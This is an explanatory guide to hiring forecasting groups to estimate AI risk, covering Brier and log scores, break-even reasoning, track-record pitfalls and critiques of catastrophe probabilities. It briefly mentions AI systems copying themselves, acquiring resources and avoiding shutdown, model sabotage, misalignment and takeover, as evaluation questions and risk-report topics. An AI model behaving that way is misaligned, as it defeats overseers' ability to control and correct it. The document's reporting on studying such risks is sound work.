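# Commissioning Outside Forecasting Groups to Estimate AI Risk

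## What a forecasting group is and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting group is a team outside the commissioning body that is paid to estimate the probabilities of stated events. Its clients are mostly governments, companies and charities that have to plan for events whose probabilities they can't look up. An insurer pricing house fires can count past fires, but a company about to release an AI model that finds security holes in software has few past releases to count, and the staff who know the model best may also have a stake in releasing it. Forecasting groups offer the judgement of people whose earlier forecasts, usually on other subjects, have been accurate. The practice relies on that accuracy carrying over to AI risk, and people who have thought hard about the question disagree on whether it does.

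### One question and its answer

Suppose the company wants to know how likely a very costly cyberattack is over the next year. Sentinel, a small team that watches for early signs of global catastrophes, published an estimate on 20 April 2026. The AI developer Anthropic had recently released one model, Claude Opus 4.7, while holding back a stronger one, Claude Mythos, as too dangerous. Sempere (2026) reported in Sentinel's newsletter that its forecasters saw a 14% chance, with a range of 5% to 25%, that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. They considered the worry about Mythos, which had led central and commercial banks to examine their exposure, and three email worms of the early 2000s (Klez, Sobig and Mydoom) that they counted as past attacks of that size. They gave a 1.6% chance to an attack bad enough for the S&P 500 share index to close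 at least 27% down within ten trading days.

The 14% is a probability forecast for an event that will either happen or not happen by a set date. Sentinel has told readers that its headline figure is the geometric mean of its forecasters' estimates (the nth root of the product of n estimates) and that the range runs from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. So one forecaster said 5% and another said 25%. The range is not a confidence interval, and adding more forecasters can widen it but not narrow it.

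The reasons behind a forecast may matter more to a client than the range does. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this field, co-founded. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that a policymaker can hardly act on an unexplained number from strangers recruited online, but can much more easily rely on analysts who can name the mechanisms behind a decision.

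A forecasting question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives an example of the kind of expert prediction that Tetlock set out to replace, which is that Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis. This sounds authoritative, but it can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline and no definition of a crisis. Sentinel's question has a date and a sum of money, but as printed it does not specify who adds up the damage. A paying client would want that written down, since two estimates of the cost of the same attack can differ by billions. Legislation sometimes provides a threshold. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), defines a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one with more than 50 deaths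 or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, because some laws on advanced AI use the same figures.

The worms provide a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. If those three were the only attacks above $15 billion since 2000, the base rate is three in about 26 years, or a little under 12% for any one year. The published 14% looks like that figure raised slightly for AI, though the newsletter doesn't show this calculation. A forecaster who started counting in 2005 and found no attack that large would get a base rate of zero. Choosing which part of the past is relevant is a judgement, and often the largest one in the forecast.

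### Calibration and the two scores

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a group is well calibrated, about 14 in every 100 events to which it gives a probability of about 14% will happen. One outcome cannot show whether a group is well calibrated. If there is no $15 billion attack by April 2027, forecasts of 5% and 25% will both look sensible.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If 14 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 14% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped a client tell which were more likely. Another forecaster gives 60% to twenty of the events, twelve of which happen, and 2.5% to the other eighty, two of which happen. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they separate the likely events from the unlikely ones, so a client can act on them.

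The Brier score measures both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example just given, the forecaster who always says 14% scores 0.12 and the more discerning one scores 0.07. The table shows how the Brier score is calculated for three single forecasts, with the logarithmic score alongside.

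| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Happened | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 | −ln 0.80 = 0.22 |
| 30% | Did not happen | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 | −ln 0.70 = 0.36 |
| 5% | Did not happen | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 | −ln 0.95 = 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.044 | 0.21 |

Somebody who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25, so 0.044 is very good. If the 5% event had happened, its Brier score would have been 0.90 instead of 0.0025, and the average would have been 0.34, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. Yet the forecaster may have done nothing wrong, because events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in twenty. Three questions are far too few to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

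The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score because it has no upper limit, whereas a Brier score on a single question cannot exceed 1. When an unlikely event occurs, a forecaster who said 5% gets a Brier score of 0.90 and one who said 0.1% gets 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 6.9, and anyone who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. This matters for rare disasters because 0.1% is a fiftieth of 5%, yet the Brier score penalizes the two forecasts almost equally if the disaster happens. The argument for the Brier score is that one reckless forecast of 0% cannot ruin an otherwise good record.

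Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is q and states p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term and makes it zero by stating p = q. Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a forecast of 50% a score of 0.5. A buyer comparing two groups should check which version each uses.

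### Where superforecasters came from

Tetlock began holding political experts to this standard in the 1980s. He asked nearly 300 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, then scored their forecasts against what happened. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that, on average, the experts beat chance only narrowly and did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past.

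In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which research teams forecast the same geopolitical questions for four years. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, paid them a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, and won by a wide margin. It put its most accurate participants into teams and called them superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) still recommend this approach to anyone with the resources. They suggest starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%.

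AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* collects Tetlock's own figures. According to these, the project beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. They also have it beating, by 25% to 30%, a prediction market in which professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information bet on outcomes and the prices served as probabilities. AI Impacts takes these percentages to mean reductions in the Brier score, so "30% better" is a score of 0.14 where the rival got 0.20.

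Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That gap is impressive, but 300 days is only ten months, and nobody became a superforecaster by answering questions about 2050.

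### Who provides forecasts

Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes Good Judgment Inc. as a spin-off from the IARPA project, set up to serve clients. FRI is closer to a research institute than a consultancy. Its best-known study is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts (people chosen for their knowledge of a subject) estimated the chance of different catastrophes. It also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

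Samotsvety is a small group that began as a team on a public forecasting site and grew by inviting people with strong forecasting records elsewhere. It says it forecasts "for fun & profit". Sentinel draws its forecasters from Samotsvety and deliberately limits itself to the shorter time-scales that suit human judgement. It uses software to sift millions of news items a week, and its forecasters then assign probabilities to what looks dangerous.

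Michael Story, a superforecaster and former managing director at Good Judgment, founded the Swift Centre. Its forecasters speak anonymously, and when they disagree, the centre publishes their differing views and the spread of probabilities, according to Swift Centre's *Who we are*. It also has the client's own subject experts work alongside its forecasters, which Swift Centre's *Our Services* calls the gold standard.

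Metaculus runs a public forecasting site with more than 11,000 resolved questions and hires out its best performers as Pro Forecasters. A client agrees on the questions with Metaculus and receives forecasts with reasoning. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, received monthly reports on respiratory disease. According to Metaculus in July 2026, every Pro had forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro on more than 900.

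The newest sellers of forecasts are companies that use AI systems as their forecasters. Mantic, a London start-up, raised $25 million in September 2026 after its system beat every human contestant in that summer's Metaculus Cup, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government. These systems' answers look much like a human group's. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system built by the firm FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and it gave four numbered reasons.

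These groups share some forecasters. In his newsletter, the superforecaster de Neufville lists work for Good Judgment, Metaculus and the Swift Centre, and he now helps Preseen, another start-up, to build AI forecasters. A client who pays two groups for independent opinions may therefore get the same person's opinion from both.

### Three kinds of question about AI risk

Near-term capability questions are about what AI systems will be able to do by a date in the near future. For example, FRI asked people who disagreed about AI risk whether an independent evaluator such as METR will conclude by 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. These questions often resolve soon enough for a client to find out who was right. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts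 against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, even though superforecasters had an excellent record in geopolitics.

Questions on harm within a few years, like Sentinel's on cyberattacks, concern money lost or people killed. Forecasters can draw some base rates from history, and the deadlines come soon enough for the client to use the results. In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models that covers losses of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford sees an advantage in starting that low, because smaller losses can be observed and may be informative about larger ones.

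Groups have also forecast catastrophe over decades. Eleven Samotsvety forecasters gave a combined probability of 25% to a takeover by misaligned AI (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. Their individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Before joining, five of the eleven had not been closely involved in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, and their combined figure was 14%. In the XPT, domain experts put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. When presenting those figures to Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such improbable events and that the true values could be higher or lower.

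Moving the deadline closer does little to make these forecasts easier to score. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts see a 0.3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The 2030 forecast will resolve soon, but if no catastrophe occurs, someone who said 3%, ten times the experts' figure, will get a Brier score of 0.0009 compared with their 0.000009, a negligible difference in any average.

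Critics object most to these long-range estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probabilities of AI-caused extinction, unlike almost all other forecasts policymakers see, don't come from a validated model or method. The paper does not criticize forecasting in general on these grounds, and one of its writers advises FRI's expert panel.

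## Deciding whether to commission an outside estimate

Before paying for a probability estimate, a company or ministry should write down the decision the estimate would inform and how high or low it would have to be to change that decision. Sometimes no believable estimate would change the decision, so there is no need to commission one.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an AI developer can add a safeguard to a model for $200 million. Without it, there is some chance p that misuse of the model will cause a $100 billion loss, and staff believe the safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would then prevent an expected loss of p times $50 billion, so it pays for itself on average only if p is above 0.4%. In general, the break-even probability is C/(rL), where C is the cost of the safeguard, L is the loss and r is the fraction by which the safeguard reduces the chance of that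 loss.

An outside estimate is worth buying only if it could change the decision. If staff put p at 10%, they would have to lower it to 0.4%, a factor of 25, before dropping the safeguard. Few people would do that on the word of outsiders, so in that case the developer should not buy the estimate.

The decision is closer when the developer's own estimate is 1%. Suppose the developer thinks a careful outside estimate has a 75% chance of raising that figure to 1.3% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 0.1%. (These average to 1%, as they should, because a developer that expected to end up lower on average should already have lowered its figure.) At 1.3% it buys the safeguard, as it would have done anyway. At 0.1% it doesn't buy the safeguard and saves $150 million, which is the $200 million cost minus the $50 million of expected loss that the safeguard would have prevented. A 25% chance of saving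 $150 million is worth $37.5 million, so the developer should pay no more than that for the estimate.

An outside estimate changes the decision only if it moves the developer's own probability across the threshold for buying the safeguard. If the developer starts at 1% and the group estimates 0.1%, the ordinary average is 0.55%, which is high enough that the developer buys the safeguard. The geometric mean, which Sentinel uses, is 0.32%, which is too low. The developer should choose how to combine the estimates before it sees the group's number.

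The other inputs can be as uncertain as p. If the safeguard cuts the chance of the loss by a tenth instead of a half, the break-even probability rises from 0.4% to 2%. If the safeguard does halve the chance, but the developer would be liable for only $10 billion of the $100 billion loss, the developer's own break-even probability is 4%. When p is between 0.4% and 4%, the safeguard is worth its cost to society but not to the developer's shareholders, so a government may have reason to commission an estimate that the developer doesn't need.

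Forecasters can also estimate how much the safeguard would help by giving the chance of the loss with and without it. These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. FRI's chief executive has written that decision makers often find such forecasts the most helpful, and gives the example of estimating how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

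### Who has commissioned forecasts

The fullest public account of an AI developer hiring forecasters is a few sentences in GPT-4's safety document, reprinted in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would set off a race among developers, which could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up the arrival of more powerful AI. It called this acceleration risk. It recruited forecasters based on their scores in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of that risk. The changes included the launch date, the publicity and the way OpenAI would make money from the model. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less than GPT-3's would each reduce acceleration.

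OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It wrote that it had first spent six months (eight in another version of the text) on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because of acceleration risk. It did not report adding any delay in response to the forecast, or explain why it hadn't. It expressed doubt about how much a quiet announcement would help, saying that recent launches had shown the limits of this approach when people can easily try the new capabilities themselves.

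Outsiders can't tell whether the forecast affected OpenAI's launch decision. OpenAI did not disclose when it consulted the forecasters or what launch date it had in mind at the time, so the March launch may already have been delayed. It also did not publish the forecasters' probabilities or say how large an effect would have justified waiting. OpenAI described its approach to forecasting acceleration as experimental.

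FRI's chief executive has written that FRI's work has had wider influence, informing frontier AI companies' decisions about their safety frameworks (their published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models) and reaching senior US national security officials and researchers at US and UK government agencies. Most of the details are confidential. FRI has disclosed that it has presented to, or is in contact with, the US Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, among others.

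The easiest case to trace involves Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a charitable funder. When it called for better benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), its public write-up cited the XPT, whose forecasters had predicted that models would soon reach top scores on most existing ones. FRI has also done commissioned research to guide the funder's grants.

These claims come from FRI, which sells forecasts and has shown its confidential cases mainly to its own funders. Its chief executive agreed with a critic that proving a forecast informed a policy doesn't prove that the effect was good. Serious organizations have bought forecasts of AI risk, but a new client will find little public evidence of what those organizations gained.

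### What developers already produce

A developer that doesn't hire forecasters may still publish a detailed assessment of its own risks. Anthropic, for example, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its own experts draft the report and assess how much of each catastrophic risk remains after safeguards. The company then explains whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer give final approval.

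Weighing risks against benefits is the same kind of decision as whether to buy the safeguard, but Anthropic describes the risks in words rather than numbers. In its first *Risk Report* (February 2026), it rated two risks "very low but not negligible": sabotage by its models, and people using them to make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research and development "very low", and the risk from novel weapons low but with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed a societal cost-benefit test. Readers can't check this conclusion against a break-even point, because most people would call both 0.3% and 0.5% very low, and a $200 million safeguard that breaks even at 0.4% is worth buying only if the risk is 0.5%.

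Verbal probabilities are even harder to use when an argument combines several of them. In the August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment across many situations. If they did, it thought catastrophic harm was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% to 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60% to 80%. The chance of unmitigated harm is then between 0.2% and 2%, a tenfold range. Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but without percentages readers can't tell how large that change was.

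Anthropic's rules require an outside review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions are so heavy that readers of the public version can't judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

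The reviewers must understand how safety tests can mislead, and must have no financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out any team that depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. A forecasting group with few other clients might not qualify. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on its evidence and reasoning, but doesn't require them to give a probability or have a track record of scored forecasts.

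The nonprofit METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR reached the same verdict in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

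Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. If both organizations had given only a probability, their figures might have been nearly the same, and nobody would have learned that the published argument was weak.

The August reviews came closer to substantive disagreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report. The terms let Anthropic veto publication, though it redacted nothing. METR saw much more private data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought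 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check that judgement. METR's wording is no more precise than Anthropic's, since "plausible" could mean 15% or 60%.

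METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models. For a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside their companies. This kind of review is better for finding flaws in a developer's safety argument than a panel of generalists who can't see the evidence. Forecasters are more useful when the answer depends on people outside the company, such as attackers, regulators or, in the GPT-4 case, rival developers.

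The European Union asks for something closer to a forecast in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. They must use at least state-of-the-art methods, but they needn't use numbers. They can give a rating such as "moderate" or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

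Signatories also agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far, and may use aggregate forecasts and surveys for this. The Code suggests forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power, as one source for analysing a risk. It doesn't oblige anyone to hire a forecasting group, but a signatory that did could use the results to meet these commitments.

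### The case against catastrophe probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely at all on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They made their case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and republished it in October 2026 with a new preface because they saw such probabilities driving public debate more than ever and thought them no more rigorous than before. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

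Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore them. But a government that bans the open release of AI models, which would let anyone download and run them, burdens people who may not share its fears. The government therefore has to justify the probability behind the ban, and it can only get that justification from the forecaster.

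Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways for a forecaster to support an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Tetlock has argued that even unusual political events have reference classes. For example, a Greek exit from the euro would have been one of many withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

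Without past cases, a forecaster might still calculate the risk from a reliable theory, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control such an AI.

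That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. If a policy had the same 0.4% break-even point as the safeguard, the median expert would support it and the median superforecaster would narrowly oppose it. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found them much like the speculation anyone might offer.

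Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions doesn't justify trusting a forecaster's estimate of AI risk. If someone who had predicted elections brilliantly announced that aliens would land within a year, they say, nobody should believe it because of the election forecasts. They add that it could take millions of scored forecasts to show that a forecaster overestimates the probability of very rare events. They don't expect averaging forecasts to help, because forecasters may share the same bias. People who worry about AI catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety research, which would push the estimates up.

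That last suspicion is hard to test, and the superforecasters in Todd's comparison underestimated AI progress. This weakens the case for assuming that their extinction estimates are too high, but it doesn't show that they are too low, since fast progress might not end in catastrophe.

### How far the objection reaches

Decision makers act on a probability even when they refuse to state one. A developer that rejects the $200 million safeguard, when cost is the only consideration, acts as if p were below 0.4%. A government that leaves open models alone because it considers the danger too speculative also acts on an unstated probability. Writing the number down at least lets other people dispute it.

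Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still object that a government may have no right to impose its implied probability on other people. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Where such policies exist, nobody needs to commission an estimate. A safeguard that cost $1 million and worked as well as the one in the example would break even at a probability of 0.002%, so a developer could buy it without commissioning a forecast.

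This option isn't available for expensive measures. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that policies should hold up in that case too. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a prediction about an unprecedented event. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for legislation, but it is less persuasive when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, because the people the release would endanger haven't agreed to that either.

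Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and that AI milestones and economic effects are more feasible to forecast than extinction. FRI's chief executive has reported that superforecasters and subject experts agree fairly well on AI's near-term contribution to biological and cyber risks, though they disagree about extinction. Agreement makes an estimate easier to defend in public, even though it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. A written account of the reasoning also makes an estimate easier to defend, and Narayanan and Kapoor want one with every forecast. They praise the XPT for publishing its forecasters' reasons and tell policymakers to ignore surveys that offer only averages.

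Doubts about track records can apply even to a narrow commercial question. The safeguard against a possible $100 billion loss has a break-even point of 0.4%, and a group's past scores are very little evidence of whether it can tell 0.4% from 0.1%. If the possible loss were $8 billion, the break-even point would be 5%. An experienced group may have made dozens of forecasts near 5%, and a client can count how many of those events happened.

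## Checking a group's track record

A client with a group's past scores still has to work out whether they came from skill or luck. Suppose 100 equally good forecasters answer the same 50 questions, and luck typically moves a forecaster's Brier score on each question 0.15 above or below the average for the 100. Over 50 questions most of that luck cancels out, so a forecaster's overall score is typically about 0.02 from the average. The luckiest of the 100 will still score about 0.05 better than average. If that person then starts a consultancy and advertises those results, they will be accurate, but the lead will probably disappear on the next 50 questions.

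So the best evidence of skill is a second set of results from people chosen for their first.

### Whether accuracy lasts

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project picked its first superforecasters after a season in which 85 questions closed. The project had randomly assigned volunteers to twelve groups, which differed in their training and in whether people worked alone, saw other people's forecasts, worked in teams or traded in a prediction market. It took the five best forecasters from each group and put these 60 people into five teams of twelve. In the second year, these teams beat everyone else by a wide margin. The researchers saw no regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow extreme ones.

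But the project had also changed how these people worked. They had excellent colleagues and made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in the regular teams. Ordinary volunteers also did better in teams than alone. The new arrangements may have hidden some decline in performance.

Tetlock's book reports that some top forecasters do worse the following year. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If luck alone had decided the rankings, only about 2% would have. Across all the project's forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. With that correlation, someone who finished two standard deviations better than average one year should finish about 1.3 better the next. That is still very good, but a buyer should expect a group's future scores to be somewhat worse than the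 ones it advertises.

Differences in skill also appear after few questions. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 volunteers who answered questions in both years. After 25 questions had closed, of which the average person had attempted 15, they identified the 100 most accurate and the 100 least accurate forecasters. On the remaining 174 questions, the top group was still more accurate, by just over half a standard deviation on average. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others. Across all 199 questions, the scores had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88, which is roughly the correlation to expect with scores on another 199 questions of the same kind.

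How much further ahead superforecasters can see is less certain. The 2015 finding (300 days against 60) covers only how well they told events from non-events. For overall accuracy, AI Impacts quotes a smaller lead from Tetlock's book, where superforecasters 300 days ahead beat regular forecasters 100 days ahead. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports a larger one. Users of the company's public site, Good Judgment Open, had worse scores 30 days before a question resolved than superforecasters had at any point up to 300 days before. The size of the lead depends heavily on who the ordinary forecasters are, and Good Judgment chose the comparison group for its own study.

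### How many questions are enough

Telling two good teams apart takes far more questions than telling the best volunteers from the worst. Suppose team A's average Brier score is 0.02 lower than team B's on the same questions, which would be a useful advantage. For scale, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts Metaculus's Pro Forecasters 0.13 ahead of base-rate forecasts. If the gap between A and B varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average gap over n questions is 0.15/√n. The average gap is twice its standard error when 0.02 = 2 × 0.15/√n, which gives n = 225.

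| Questions | Standard error of the gap | Gap of 0.02 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.030 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 1.3 |
| 225 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| 450 | 0.007 | 2.8 |

Even 225 questions may not be enough. If A's true advantage is 0.02, the measured gap will fall below 0.02 about half the time, and a buyer who requires a gap of two standard errors will then fail to identify the better team. An 80% chance of identifying it requires about 450 questions. Some individual forecasters have answered that many, but a buyer can compare the teams only on questions both have answered.

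The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. A team that answered nine questions about each of 25 elections has 225 results, but one misleading poll could skew all nine forecasts for that election. If the gaps between the two teams' scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each election, the 225 questions provide only as much information as 225/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 45 independent ones.

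A buyer with the full data can check this by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the existing results and recalculating the gap each time. Drawing whole elections instead of single questions accounts for the correlation. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, applied a bootstrap test to economic forecasters and found evidence that some assigned better probabilities than others.

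A single surprise can reverse a ranking in a short record. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

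### What inflates a record

The simplest way for a group to improve its average Brier score is to answer easy questions. A team that scores 0.16 on hard questions can lower its average to 0.08 by answering an equal number of near-certain ones at 99%. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project could choose their questions, so the researchers standardized scores within each question to compare each person with others who answered it. A raw Brier score on a group's website doesn't include that adjustment.

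Late forecasts have a similar effect. The table gives second-year scores from Mellers and colleagues for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are halved to match the version of the Brier score used here.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained, in regular teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
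| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Untrained people working alone did almost as well in the final week as superforecasters did in the first. A client who needs an estimate before a product launch is buying something like a first-week forecast, so an average that includes final-week forecasts overstates the accuracy the client can expect.

Frequent updating can improve a forecaster's score even after the outcome is known. In *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, a tournament participant recalls sometimes changing a forecast a couple of days before the question closed, once the event had or hadn't happened, which noticeably improved scores that averaged over time. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that the accuracy score on Good Judgment Open gives too little weight to timing.

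People can also confuse the two versions of the Brier score. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) writes out the doubled version for a correct 60% forecast but gives the answer as 0.16, when the formula comes to 0.32. Someone compiling a sales document could make the same mistake, since specialists did.

Some forecasts are never scored. During the tournament, people who skipped a question received the average score of others in their group, so avoiding a baffling question carried no penalty on the leaderboard. (The researchers left these filled-in scores out of their analysis.) A consultancy has more freedom to choose what it shows, and can omit confidential work, unresolved questions, and tournaments in which it did badly. If it enters six tournaments, it can list only the two it won without saying anything false.

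Sellers may also present a team's score as if it described each member. Suppose three forecasters say 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. An average forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores, because squaring makes large errors count disproportionately. This is a good reason to hire a team, but the team's score is likely to overstate the accuracy of whichever member does the client's work.

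### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters, that they beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, is also based on a group's score. The columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post in November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepts.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Arb Research, a consultancy run by the forecaster Misha Yagudin, reviews the evidence on how the two groups compare. Its main source is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, a manager at IARPA, and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project with the intelligence agencies' own prediction market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15 and the market had 0.23 (lower is better), a difference reported as 34.7%.

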